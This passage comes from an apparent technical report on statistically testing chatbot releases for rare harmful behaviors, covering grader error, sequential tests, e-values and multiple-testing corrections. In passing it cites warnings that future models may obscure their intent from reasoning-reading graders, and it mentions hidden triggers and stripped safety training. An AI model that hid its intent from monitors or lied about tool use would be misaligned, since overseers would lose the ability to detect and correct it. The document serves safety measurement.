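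Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb for how many human labels this saves when machine labels are plentiful. The fraction saved is roughly the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, which can be calculated from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. With a grader that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, telling a flattery rate of 10% from one of 11% would take about 6,400 human labels per arm instead of 14,750. For the rare behavior in the worked example, the squared correlation is under 5% in the control arm and about 9% in the treatment arm, so detecting a doubling would still take about 435,000 human labels per arm instead of 471,000 (own arithmetic).

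PPI therefore works well for flattery but poorly for delusions, at least when people label a simple random sample, because nearly all the replies they check for delusions are innocent. The grader can instead choose which replies people label, but this needs care. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports "severe undercoverage" for an adaptive method of this kind on a dataset of rare events, meaning that the method's confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

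For common outcomes, the evidence favors PPI over the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons each, they treated a random 10% of the human choices as known and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to grade the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals from PPI++ averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, out of a possible range of 0 to 1. Uncorrected machine labels did worst, and in some cases their intervals never contained the true value.

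Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen anyway, because it remains valid when the human-labeled examples have a different base rate from the replies under test, while PPI can be biased in that case. This helps a company that wants to reuse old labels, but it matters less in an A/B test, where the company can label a fresh random sample from each arm.

### When the grader errs more in one arm

If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in both arms, false flags add about the same amount to both reported rates. This makes a real change harder to detect, but it doesn't make a change appear where there is none. Random assignment can't guarantee equal mistake rates, because it balances the users, and the grader's mistakes also depend on what the chatbot writes. A new version may write differently.

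Suppose a new version is no more dangerous than the old one but has a warmer style, and the grader mistakes warmth for agreement slightly more often. Its specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.895%, and the reported rate rises from 105 to 110 per 100,000, the same increase as if the true rate had doubled. A change in specificity can also hide a real change. If the true rate doubles but a drier style lowers the false-positive rate from 100 to 95 per 100,000, the reported rate is 105 per 100,000 in both arms (own arithmetic).

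*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of such a comparison going badly wrong. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that assumed the same error rates for both models increased the apparent gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.4 to 49.3. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

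Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model, along with the difference between them. A low J or a large difference is a warning. But on math questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction still produced a significant gap even though the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. Youden's J is also a poor guide for rare behaviors. The grader in the worked example has a nearly perfect J of 0.999, but 95% of its flags are false. The false-positive rate divided by the reported rate would be more informative.

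The grader may also miss more misbehavior in one arm than in the other. For several kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tools, OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. If a new version did either, its measured rate of lying could fall even if it lied as often as the old one.

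### Checking the grader with blinded human labels

The most useful check is to have people read the flagged replies from both arms, mixed together and with the version hidden. In the worked example, with 471,000 replies per arm, the grader would flag about 495 in the control arm, and people would confirm about 24 of them. If the true rate had doubled in the treatment arm, the grader would flag about 518 replies there and people would confirm about 47. If only the grader's specificity had changed, people would confirm about 24 in each arm (own arithmetic). Comparing confirmed flags therefore doesn't require the grader to have the same false-positive rate in both arms.

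Blinding matters because a reviewer who expects the new version to be worse may read its replies less charitably. Blinding won't always work, since someone who uses the chatbot regularly can often recognize a version by its style.

Reading the flagged replies can't show whether the grader is more sensitive to bad replies from one version than from the other, because the ones it misses aren't flagged. One test is to collect confirmed bad replies, rewrite them in the style of each version, and see how many the grader catches in each style. About 200 examples per style would be enough to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% (own arithmetic). The rewritten replies may be easier to spot than natural ones, so finding no difference is only moderately reassuring.

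Human labels are an imperfect standard too. When mental health clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Having several people review each reply can help. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three human reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

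Whenever a rare rate suddenly rises, Dobi and colleagues rerun the grader on the same items and have experts review the positives that influenced the estimate most before accepting the rise as real. The false flags that experts find are usually borderline content and rarely harmless. The same may be true of chatbots. If a new version produces many more replies that almost feed a delusion, the grader's count of real cases will be wrong, but the chatbot's behavior has still changed in a way the company should probably investigate.

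## Checking the results while the test is running

An A/B test exposes people to a version that may be worse than the old one. Suppose a company tests only for an increase, accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants 80% power to detect a rise from 5 to 10 bad replies per 100,000. It needs about 371,000 graded replies per arm. If the new version actually quadruples the rate, the treatment arm will contain about 74 bad replies by the end, against about 19 in the control arm (own arithmetic). The difference would be clear long before then, so waiting for the full sample would needlessly prolong the harm.

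Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reported that people generally considered it unethical and inefficient to wait for every patient's result before drawing conclusions. It described a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 investigators had analyzed the results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

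A chatbot team with a live dashboard can check the results every minute. This becomes a problem if the team applies an ordinary test at each check and stops at the first significant result.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

The 5% false alarm rate of an ordinary test applies to a single look. As data arrive, the measured difference between two identical versions drifts up and down by chance, and each look gives it another opportunity to be past the threshold. Pocock gives the probability of at least one false alarm when every look uses the ordinary 5% threshold and the looks are equally spaced:

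| Number of looks | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests on separate samples would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time (own arithmetic). Checking one growing sample five times carries a lower risk because each check includes the data from the earlier ones, but the risk still rises with every further check. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that someone willing to wait indefinitely for a P value below 5% is certain to get one. In simulations from *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), checking an ordinary test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced a false alarm about 35% of the time.

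These figures combine apparent rises and falls in harm. A team that stops only for apparent rises would have a false alarm rate of about 7% with five looks and 10% with ten (own arithmetic). A company might accept these rates because a missed harm can be much worse than a false alarm.

Repeated checks are more dangerous when the team is hoping for a pass. In a non-inferiority test, a version that is worse by exactly the margin should pass only 2.5% of the time. If the team checks ten times and launches as soon as the version passes, that chance rises to about 10% (our calculation). More checks can raise it further. In a simulation in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% interval raised a one-sided error rate from 2.5% to 16.4%.

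### Group-sequential boundaries

The simplest remedy is to plan a fixed number of looks and use a P value threshold stricter than 5% at each one. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, that threshold must be 1.58% for five looks or 1.06% for ten.

Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analyzed five times. At the last analysis, tumors had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and in a larger share of patients on the other, with a P value just below 5%. The difference would have been significant in an ordinary test, but the threshold for five analyses was 1.58%, so he judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

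The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. Its thresholds are easiest to compare with Pocock's as z values, the measured difference divided by its standard error. An ordinary test needs a z value of 1.96. For three equally spaced looks, the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives these thresholds:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.289 | 3.471 |
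| 2 | 2.289 | 2.454 |
| 3 | 2.289 | 2.004 |

The O'Brien–Fleming threshold is a constant divided by the square root of the fraction of the data collected so far, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains. With a third of the data collected, the threshold is 2.004 / √(1/3), or 3.471.

Because the last threshold is close to 1.96, the O'Brien–Fleming method needs little extra data. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a trial of kidney treatment in intensive care that planned three analyses this way and needed 560 patients instead of 546. Pocock's method requires a larger maximum sample. With two looks and 90% power, that maximum is 10% larger than an ordinary test's sample. But if the effect is as large as planned, the test often stops at the first look, and the average sample is 22% smaller than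 an ordinary test's.

Pocock's boundary seems the better choice for a chatbot test that monitors harm, because the size of any rise in harm is very uncertain and the company gains most from stopping early when the rise is large. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits a team that expects to run the full test and only wants protection against a disaster.

The kidney trial scheduled its looks after 90, 180 and 270 deaths instead of on fixed dates. This also makes sense for rare chatbot behaviors, because power depends on the number of cases. Companies that can't stick to a schedule can use an "alpha spending" function, which sets how much of the 5% false positive risk the test may use up by the time it has collected a given fraction of the data. The team can then choose the number and timing of looks during the test, as long as the results don't influence the choice. Checking again an hour later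 because the last look was nearly significant would break this condition.

### A running likelihood ratio for rare cases

When a behavior is rare, the natural time to check the results is whenever a new case appears. A different kind of test allows this, with no limit on the number of checks.

Suppose the two arms are the same size and people have confirmed every case. If the new version behaves like the old one, each case is equally likely to come from either arm. If the new version has doubled the rate, the treatment arm produces two cases for every one in the control arm, so each case has a 2/3 chance of coming from treatment. The test compares these two hypotheses case by case:

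1. Start with a score of 1.
2. If the next case comes from the treatment arm, multiply the score by (2/3) / (1/2), or 4/3.
3. If it comes from the control arm, multiply the score by (1/3) / (1/2), or 2/3.
4. If the score reaches 20, stop the test and report a rise.

The score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the sequence of cases is if the treatment doubles the rate than if it changes nothing. If the first eleven cases all came from the treatment arm, the score would be 23.7, which is above the threshold of 20, and the test would stop. After 30 cases, at least 22 must have come from the treatment arm for the score to reach 20 (own arithmetic).

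The threshold is 20 because 1/20 is the 5% false alarm rate. If nothing has changed, the next case multiplies the score by 4/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, and the average of the two is exactly 1. The expected score therefore stays at 1 however long the test runs. If more than 5% of such tests reached 20 and stopped there, those tests alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible because no score can be negative. This argument gives Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939:

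P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Here α is the false alarm rate. The word "ever" covers every look at the results, so the team can check after each case and stop whenever it likes.

If the new version has doubled the rate, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.0566 per case. It has to rise by ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 53 cases. The true average is nearer 55, because the score usually jumps past 20 rather than landing exactly on it. A fixed test for rises with the same false alarm rate and 80% power needs about 56 cases. The sequential test therefore needs almost the same number of cases on average, but it will detect any true doubling if it runs long enough. Half of these sequential tests stop within about 43 cases (own arithmetic).

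The test stops much earlier when the harm is worse than expected. If the rate quadruples, the same test stops after about 21 cases on average, or about 84,000 replies per arm. By then the treatment arm has produced about 17 bad replies, compared with 74 in a fixed test (own arithmetic).

Changes in users' behavior over time don't undermine this test if they affect both arms equally. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, show that when the rate rises and falls by the same factor in every arm, each arm's probability of producing the next case stays the same. If the number of people in crisis doubles for a week, both arms produce more cases and the test reaches a result sooner.

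### Averaging over possible rises

A test designed to detect a doubling can miss a smaller rise. With a 30% rise, only 57% of cases come from the treatment arm, and the score tends to shrink because each control case lowers it by more than each treatment case raises it. The test is guaranteed to detect only rises above about 41% (own arithmetic).

The mixture sequential probability ratio test, which Johari and colleagues adapted for A/B tests, solves this by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible effects:

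Λₙ = ∫ [f_θ(data) / f₀(data)] dH(θ)

f₀ is the probability of the first n observations if nothing has changed, f_θ is their probability if the effect is θ, and H is a set of weights chosen in advance. An average of fair bets is still a fair bet, so the threshold is still 1/α. The test will eventually detect any real effect, however small.

If every possible share of cases in the treatment arm gets equal weight, and k of n cases come from treatment, the integral gives a score of 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. If exactly two-thirds of the cases come from treatment, this score reaches 20 after about 90 cases instead of 53 (own arithmetic). The test needs the extra cases because it doesn't require a guess at the size of the rise and also looks for falls. Concentrating the weights on plausible rises would reduce the number of extra cases.

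The weights don't need to be chosen precisely. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, a tenfold error in the spread of the weights lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and a thousandfold error doubled its length. The method went into a commercial A/B testing platform in January 2015. For use on ordinary dashboards, Johari and colleagues turned the score into an "always valid" P value, which is one divided by the highest score so far. A user can act on it the first time it falls below 5%.

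### E-values and confidence sequences

These scores are e-values, which are measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis (here, no change) is true. Analysts can update an e-value as data arrive, and Ville's inequality then limits the false alarm rate. Statisticians often describe this as a gambler starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

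Independent e-values can be multiplied, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains, whereas combining P values from successive tests usually requires special corrections. If a first test ends with an e-value of 6 and a second test on new users gives 4, the combined value is 24 (own arithmetic), which is enough to report a rise even though neither result is enough by itself.

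A company also needs to know how large the rise might be. It can run a separate sequential test for every possible ratio between the two rates and keep the ratios that have not been rejected. These form a confidence sequence, an interval that the company can update after every case. The interval has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio throughout the test, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at a single planned time. The company can therefore stop the test as soon as the upper end of the interval falls below its safety margin, and the chance of passing a harmful version will stay within the stated limit.

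### When one person produces many cases

The worked example assumes that cases are independent, but one user can produce many cases, all in the same arm. Eleven consecutive bad replies to one user in the treatment arm would stop the test, even if the two versions were identical. Ville's inequality no longer limits the rate of false alarms in this situation, because the next case is not equally likely to come from either arm.

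The simplest solution is to count only each user's first case, so that the test compares the numbers of affected users. Other methods can handle several observations per user. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops confidence sequences for such grouped data.

False flags slow the test down. If half of the flags in the control arm are false and the new version doubles the true rate, 60% of flags come from the new version instead of 67%. The test for a doubling would then take about 300 flags on average instead of 55 cases (own arithmetic). The company should therefore add only confirmed cases to the score. Reviewers need to confirm cases quickly, because the new version stays live while a backlog builds up.

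### Vaccine safety

Vaccine safety researchers have long used sequential tests to look for rare harm. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health care organizations, has used them since 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Its analysts check incoming medical records at short intervals for an excess of seizures or other adverse events after vaccination.

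A common method is Martin Kulldorff's maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, it finds the increase in risk that best fits the data and calculates how much better that increase explains them than no increase does. In a comparison with equal arms and k of n cases in the treatment arm, the log likelihood ratio is

k × ln(2k/n) + (n − k) × ln(2(n − k)/n)

MaxSPRT calculates its likelihood ratio using the increase that best fits the data so far, or zero increase if the treatment arm has no excess events. Because MaxSPRT chooses that increase after seeing the data, the ratio averages more than 1 even when the treatment has no effect, so the 1/α threshold doesn't apply. Analysts instead calculate a critical value before the test from the false alarm rate, the number of looks and the expected amount of data, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic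 error in safety surveillance* describes.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The test detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and did not flag either of the two negative controls. These results are encouraging, but five drugs are too few to estimate the method's power.

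A sequential test controls the errors caused by repeated looks, but it can't correct a biased comparison, which is a risk without a randomized control group. The Datalink team had this problem in an early attempt to use its system on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The older vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, contrary to the studies done before the newer one's approval. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

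Medical records can also change after an analyst has tested them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the usual methods assume data from earlier looks stay fixed. A chatbot company would break this assumption if it improved its grader halfway through a test and relabeled the old conversations. Keeping the original grader until the test ends would be safer.

### Software rollouts at Netflix

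Netflix uses sequential tests when it releases new versions of its app to small groups of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains that the company's developers had been running ordinary tests repeatedly to catch faults early. The resulting false alarms sent them looking for problems that didn't exist and made the tests harder to trust.

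In one rollout, the new version increased the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The sequential P value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts in 11 seconds. The existing approach would have taken at least 30 minutes.

Netflix compares the whole distribution of delays instead of the average. If waits get much longer for a few users with slow connections and slightly shorter for many others, the average can stay the same. The same can happen when a chatbot becomes slightly better for most people and much worse for a few.

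A rare chatbot behavior would take longer to detect because cases arrive more slowly. Suppose each arm gets 1% of the traffic on the hypothetical service with 100 million replies a day, and the behavior appears in 5 per 100,000 replies in one arm and 10 per 100,000 in the other. The two arms together would produce about 150 cases a day, so the test for a doubling would take about nine hours on average if the company graded every reply immediately (own arithmetic).

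Lindon and colleagues also warn that their method for counting events assumes the typical time between events stays constant. This is reasonable for a test that lasts seconds, but less so for rare events, because usage varies over the day. They suggest comparing the share of events in each arm instead, as in the worked example.

A sequential test needs a rule for ending when nothing is wrong. Without one, a test of two identical versions would usually run forever. Netflix's test also stops when its confidence band shows that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer sets.

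### Richter and colleagues' audit for behavioral shifts

An early application to language models was an offline audit. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, wanted a quick way to tell whether a model's behavior had changed after further training. Their test gives the same prompts to the old and new models, and a grader scores each reply from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, then bets on how the two models' scores will differ. Each pair of replies multiplies the bettor's wealth by

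[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b and b′ are the scores of the old and new models' replies and φ is the network's output. The test reports a change if the wealth reaches 20.

The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore differences too small to matter. The size of a difference here is how well a network of this type can tell the two sets of scores apart. If the true difference is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The bet therefore remains fair or unfavorable, and the false alarm rate stays below 5%.

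In the main case study, Richter and colleagues looked for toxic language. They removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B by training them on unsafe answers, and saved 10 versions of each model during this training. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

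The researchers then trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks to see whether its toxicity changed by accident. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, which was how much Llama's scores shifted when they changed only its sampling settings, such as how random its word choices were. At low tolerances like this one, the test detected all five retrained models every time with 4,000 prompts, so a company can change a chatbot's behavior without meaning to. The most toxic model, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, scored worse than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

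The test would be much less useful for rare behaviors in ordinary conversations. Richter and colleagues used prompts from a dataset for studying toxicity, and their grader gave every reply a score, so even a few hundred replies were informative. A few hundred ordinary conversations would probably contain no cases of a behavior with a base rate of 5 per 100,000. The tolerance of 0.0038 would also be far too generous, because with a yes-or-no grader it would allow any rise of less than 380 per 100,000 (own arithmetic). Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that general testing may never reveal.

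*E-valuator* (2025) extends these methods by applying sequential tests within a single task. As an AI agent works, a second model scores its progress, and the test raises an alarm when the scores look more like those of a failed attempt than a successful one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose new test cases based on earlier results and stop when they like. This could help with rare failures, since an auditor who finds one bad reply can then try similar prompts. But such a search can't measure how often the failure occurs in normal use.

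*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring after release as change-point detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of scores departs from its usual pattern. The possible causes it lists include changes in users, prompts, and the model. A company could use this kind of monitor to detect a change after a full release, when there is no longer a control arm, but it would need another experiment to find out whether the model caused it.

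### What early stopping costs

Being able to stop the test at any time requires a wider interval at any given sample size. For example, if 60 of a test's 90 cases come from the treatment arm, an ordinary 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, while the confidence sequence with equal weights runs from 1.0 to 4.2 (own arithmetic). A company that had planned to look only once would get a more precise estimate from the same data with the ordinary interval.

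A sequential test also has less power than a fixed test if it has a deadline. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) gives an example with 100 observations in which a fixed test has 91% power and a sequential likelihood ratio test has 79%, even though the sequential test is given the true effect size. In the worked example, the sequential test would detect a doubling within 56 cases only about 65% of the time. For 80% power, the company would have to allow about 530,000 replies per arm instead of 371,000 (own arithmetic). Tests of an unchanged version would nearly always use the full allowance, so harmless releases would account for most of the extra replies.

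Newer methods try to reduce this drawback. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a method that starts from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. At each step, the company calculates the probability that the test would end with a significant result if all the remaining data came from identical versions, and stops if that probability is high enough. For example, if the final test has a 4% false alarm rate and the company stops at a probability of 80%, the overall false alarm rate is at most 4% / 80% = 5% (own arithmetic). Holmes and Walker report nearly optimal power. The method suits a company that can plan a maximum sample but wants the option of stopping sooner.

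Early stopping also exaggerates the effect. To reach the threshold after only a few cases, a test needs an unusually lopsided split. These are some of the points at which the test for a doubling can stop (own arithmetic):

| Total cases | Treatment cases | Control cases | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15 | 3 | 5 times |
| 30 | 22 | 8 | 2.75 times |
| 54 | 36 | 18 | 2 times |
| 90 | 57 | 33 | 1.7 times |

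If the rate has truly doubled, roughly 60% of tests stop early enough to overstate the rise, some of them badly. Tests that stop late understate it. A team that stops after 18 cases has good evidence of a rise, but not good evidence that the new version is five times as dangerous. It can get a better estimate without exposing more users by grading conversations from both arms that it had collected but not yet examined. Those conversations didn't affect the decision to stop, so they give an unbiased estimate of the rise.

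## Testing many behaviors at once

Testing many behaviors at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing one behavior repeatedly does. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Suppose a company tests 20 independent behaviors, each at a 5% false alarm rate, and the new version has changed none of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company counts only apparent increases, the chance is still 40% (own arithmetic).

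### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 behaviors, a P value has to fall below 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the 20 separate chances, which is 5%. This holds even if the behaviors tend to rise and fall together.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. The analyst sorts the P values, compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first P value above its threshold. The threshold can loosen after the first alarm because, if that alarm was real, only 19 tests could still raise a false one. If it was false, the analyst has already made at least one error, and more false alarms don't change that.

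The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. To limit this rate to 5% when testing 20 behaviors, the analyst finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest P value is at most k × 5%/20, or k × 0.25%, and reports the k behaviors with the smallest P values. Roughly speaking, this threshold would let through at most 20 × k × 0.25% = 0.05k false alarms on average, or 5% of the k behaviors reported.

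Here are the six smallest P values from an invented test of 20 behaviors. All six behaviors appeared to increase, and the other 14 P values are above 5%.

| Behavior | P value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.250% | 0.25% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.26% | 0.25% | 0.263% | 0.50% |
| Feeding delusions | 0.80% | 0.25% | 0.278% | 0.75% |
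| Self-harm advice | 0.95% | 0.25% | 0.294% | 1.00% |
| Harassment | 2.1% | 0.25% | 0.313% | 1.25% |
| Fabricated facts | 3.8% | 0.25% | 0.333% | 1.50% |

Without correction, the company would report all six behaviors. Under Bonferroni it would report only flattery, and under Holm, emotional reliance as well. Under Benjamini–Hochberg it would report the first four. The result for feeding delusions misses its own threshold of 0.75% but still counts, because self-harm advice, further down the list, meets its threshold of 1.00%.

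If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so Benjamini–Hochberg must keep the chance of any alarm at 5%, just as Bonferroni does. It allows a higher chance of a false alarm only when there are real changes. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) reports simulations in which one metric had clearly changed and the rest had not, and the chance of at least one false alarm was about 9%.

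Because of this looseness, adding other metrics to the list can change which safety behaviors are reported. Suppose the company adds 20 style metrics, such as reply length and emoji use, to the invented test, and the new version has obviously changed all of them. The threshold for harassment rises from 1.25% to about 3.1% (own arithmetic), so Benjamini–Hochberg now reports it, although the evidence about harassment hasn't changed. The 5% limit applies to the whole list of 40, so most of the false alarms could be among the safety behaviors. A company that uses this method should probably keep style metrics in a separate list.

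### What the correction costs

For 80% power, the required sample is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is the significance threshold in standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for 20 behaviors raises z from 1.96 to 3.02 and the required sample by 90%. To detect a doubling from 5 per 100,000, a test would need about 896,000 replies per arm instead of 471,000. The required sample grows slowly relative to the number of behaviors, increasing by 21% for two, 49% for five and 138% for a hundred (own arithmetic).

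If a company can't collect more conversations, correcting for multiple tests reduces its power. With 471,000 replies per arm, a Bonferroni correction over 20 behaviors lowers the chance of detecting the doubling from 80% to 41%. The correction also matters when counts are very small. In an exact test, six cases in the treatment arm and none in the control arm are enough for a significant result without the correction, but with it the treatment arm needs ten (own arithmetic).

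Switching to a more sophisticated correction adds only a little power. In Schultzberg's simulation of eight independent metrics, all with a moderate real effect, Bonferroni detected at least one effect 78.3% of the time and Benjamini–Hochberg 83.0%. When only one metric had really changed, Benjamini–Hochberg's advantage was under one percentage point, because both methods compare the smallest P value to the same threshold. A release with a single hidden harm is therefore about as hard to catch with either method.

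Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg also make it harder to put limits on the size of a change, which a company that has just found a rise in self-harm advice will want to know. With Bonferroni, the analyst can give every behavior a confidence interval that agrees with the test by using 99.75% intervals instead of 95% ones. Schultzberg explains that the intervals that go with Holm's method usually give no useful limit for the metrics that came out significant.

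### Should safety metrics be corrected?

Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's testing platform, favors strict correction. He argues that each false positive leads a specific team to launch a feature that does nothing, and that people who notice a high false alarm rate start discounting the results and checking them by other means. He cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects tested on another commercial platform were truly zero. When he applied different rules to 1,296 past Spotify experiments, 32.3% of comparisons qualified for launch without correction, 28.0% with Benjamini–Hochberg, 27.7% with Holm and 23.1% with Bonferroni. Nobody knows how many of the extra launches under the less strict rules would have been real improvements.

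The European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) takes a different view of side effects. If researchers run many tests only to flag possible risks, it considers correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It adds that P values have very limited value for side effects, because a substantial difference is worrying whatever its P value. Suppose the treatment arm of a chatbot test contains eight replies with unsafe self-harm advice and the control arm two. Somebody should read the eight replies, even though the P value is 11% (own arithmetic), too high for any correction method to report a rise.

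Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, find no consensus among medical researchers on whether to correct safety outcomes for multiple testing. They note that one widely used guideline considers correction useful even though missed harms are the greater concern. *Efficacy and Safety of CAR-T Cell Therapy and Bispecific Antibodies* made 72 comparisons of side effects in patients with a blood cancer. Of these, 23 were significant at 5%, and 17 remained so after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. If there were no real differences, one would expect three or four significant results out of 72 (own arithmetic), so the six that lost significance may well include some real differences.

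Suppose one release in ten doubles one of 20 rare behaviors and the others change nothing. Over 100 releases, tests with 471,000 replies per arm and no correction would catch eight of the ten doublings, but would also report a false rise in 36 of the other 90 releases. With a Bonferroni correction, the tests would report a false rise in only about two of those 90 releases, but would catch only four of the ten doublings (own arithmetic).

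Schultzberg's reasoning seems to support a looser threshold for safety tests. He says that strict thresholds make sense when a false positive is much worse than a missed effect. At Spotify, a false positive leads to the launch of a useless feature, but in a safety test a missed effect is usually the worse error. His point about base rates is also weaker for chatbots, because a new model is much more likely than a redesigned menu to change many behaviors.

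His point about trust still holds, and how many false alarms are acceptable depends largely on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only makes someone read the flagged replies, 20 uncorrected tests produce one false alarm per harmless release on average, which a team can handle. 200 tests would produce ten, and people would soon stop reading the replies. Even one per release is too many if an alarm blocks the release automatically.

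### When every behavior has to pass

Schultzberg and colleagues show that testing many behaviors doesn't require a stricter false alarm rate when a version must pass a non-inferiority test on every one. A version that gives unsafe self-harm advice much more often still has to pass the self-harm test, and adding other tests can't make that easier.

Adding tests makes a harmless version more likely to fail at least one. If each test passes a harmless version 80% of the time, the version passes all of ten independent tests only 11% of the time, and all of 20 only about 1% of the time. For a harmless version to pass all 20 tests 80% of the time, each test needs 99% power. Ruling out a doubling from 5 per 100,000 then takes about 1.5 million replies per arm instead of 653,000 (own arithmetic).

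Spotify's deterioration tests can also stop a launch. Schultzberg and colleagues set a separate limit on the false positive rate for these tests and divide it among all the metrics, so that harmless versions don't fail too often. For a chatbot with 20 behaviors, this is the Bonferroni correction again, with the same loss of power.

### Naming a few behaviors in advance

A company can limit the increase in sample size by deciding before the test which behaviors matter most. If it splits the 5% false-positive rate evenly among three behaviors, each gets 1.67%, and the required sample rises by 33% instead of 90% (own arithmetic). If it chose after seeing the results, it could pick the three behaviors with the smallest P values, which would raise the false-positive rate above 5% again.

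The shares can be unequal, and for chatbots they probably should be. Common behaviors produce so many cases that a test can detect shifts in them even at a very strict threshold. Suppose three behaviors occur in 5 of every 100,000 replies and get 1.5% each, while 17 others, which occur in at least 10 per 100,000, share the remaining 0.5%. About 643,000 replies per arm would then give at least 80% power to detect a doubling of any of the 20, compared with 896,000 under equal shares (own arithmetic). If the company also checks its results repeatedly, it can spread each behavior's share over the planned looks.

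EMEA describes another method, in which researchers rank the outcomes in advance and test each at the full 5% level, but stop at the first one that isn't significant. This suits a drug company that wants to claim several benefits. It would be a bad way to look for harm, because if self-harm advice came first and showed no significant change, a chatbot company could never report a rise in replies that feed delusions.

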